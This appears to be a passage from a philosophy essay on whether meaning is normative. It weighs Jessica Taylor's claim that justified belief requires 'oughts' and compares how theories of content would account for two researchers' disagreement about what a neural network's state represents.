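Jessica Taylor has defended a much more general claim, that people can't justify factual beliefs without accepting some "oughts". If I believe there is a plate on my desk because I can see it, I am relying on my eyes to do what they are there to do. If I believe a theorem because I have checked the proof, I must have tried to read the symbols properly and follow each step. I can't regard my belief as justified while thinking it didn't matter whether I did any of this.

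An obvious objection is that a computer program can prove theorems without accepting that it ought to do anything, and cats seem to find their way around furniture without any view about what their eyes are for. Taylor answers that her claim concerns reflective agents, who can ask why their own beliefs are likely to be true. This restriction makes the claim more plausible but much weaker, because even people seldom ask this. She also uses "ought" in a thin sense, in which believing that I ought to do something amounts to having it as an aim. A critic could accept that careful thinkers have aims and still deny that anything obliges them to have those aims.

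In any case, her argument applies to any claim, not just claims about content. Nina must have labelled her photographs carefully to be justified in saying that the state means "horse", but she must also have counted carefully to be justified in saying that the network has 12 layers, and nobody concludes from this that the number of layers is a normative matter. Oskar could also accept all these standards of careful work without changing his mind about the state.

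### What do Nina and Oskar disagree about?

Each theory of content gives a different answer:

| Theory | What they disagree about |
|---|---|
| Function theory | What training selected the state for |
| Interpretationism | Which content makes better sense of what the network does |
| Rules determine content | Which rule is in force for the state |
| Ginsborg | Which uses the network is disposed to make and to take as appropriate |
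| Gibbard | What to accept if one were the network |
| Brandom | What to hold the network to |
| Kripke's sceptic | Nothing, since no fact could make either of them right |

On the function theory, it is surprising that the two researchers still disagree. They know the whole training history, so if it shows that the state was selected for responding to horses, Oskar has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If both have reasoned well, they probably hold different versions of the theory, like Millikan and Neander, who disagree about the frog. Interpretationists can say something similar, or say that the two contents fit equally well and neither researcher is wrong. On Ginsborg's account, the researchers might disagree about whether the network takes anything to be appropriate, but that would be a dispute about whether the state means anything, and both think it does.

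Gibbard and Brandom can most easily explain why agreement on the facts doesn't end the argument, but they may make it too much like a moral argument. Suppose Nina wants to know which of the network's responses further training is likely to remove, and Oskar wants to predict when an alarm connected to it will go off. Once they realise that they have different purposes, each may accept the other's use of a different label. Two doctors who disagree about whether to lie to a patient can't resolve their disagreement this way. Even after one explains that he wants to spare the patient distress and the other that she wants to respect the patient's wishes, they still have to decide what to tell the patient.
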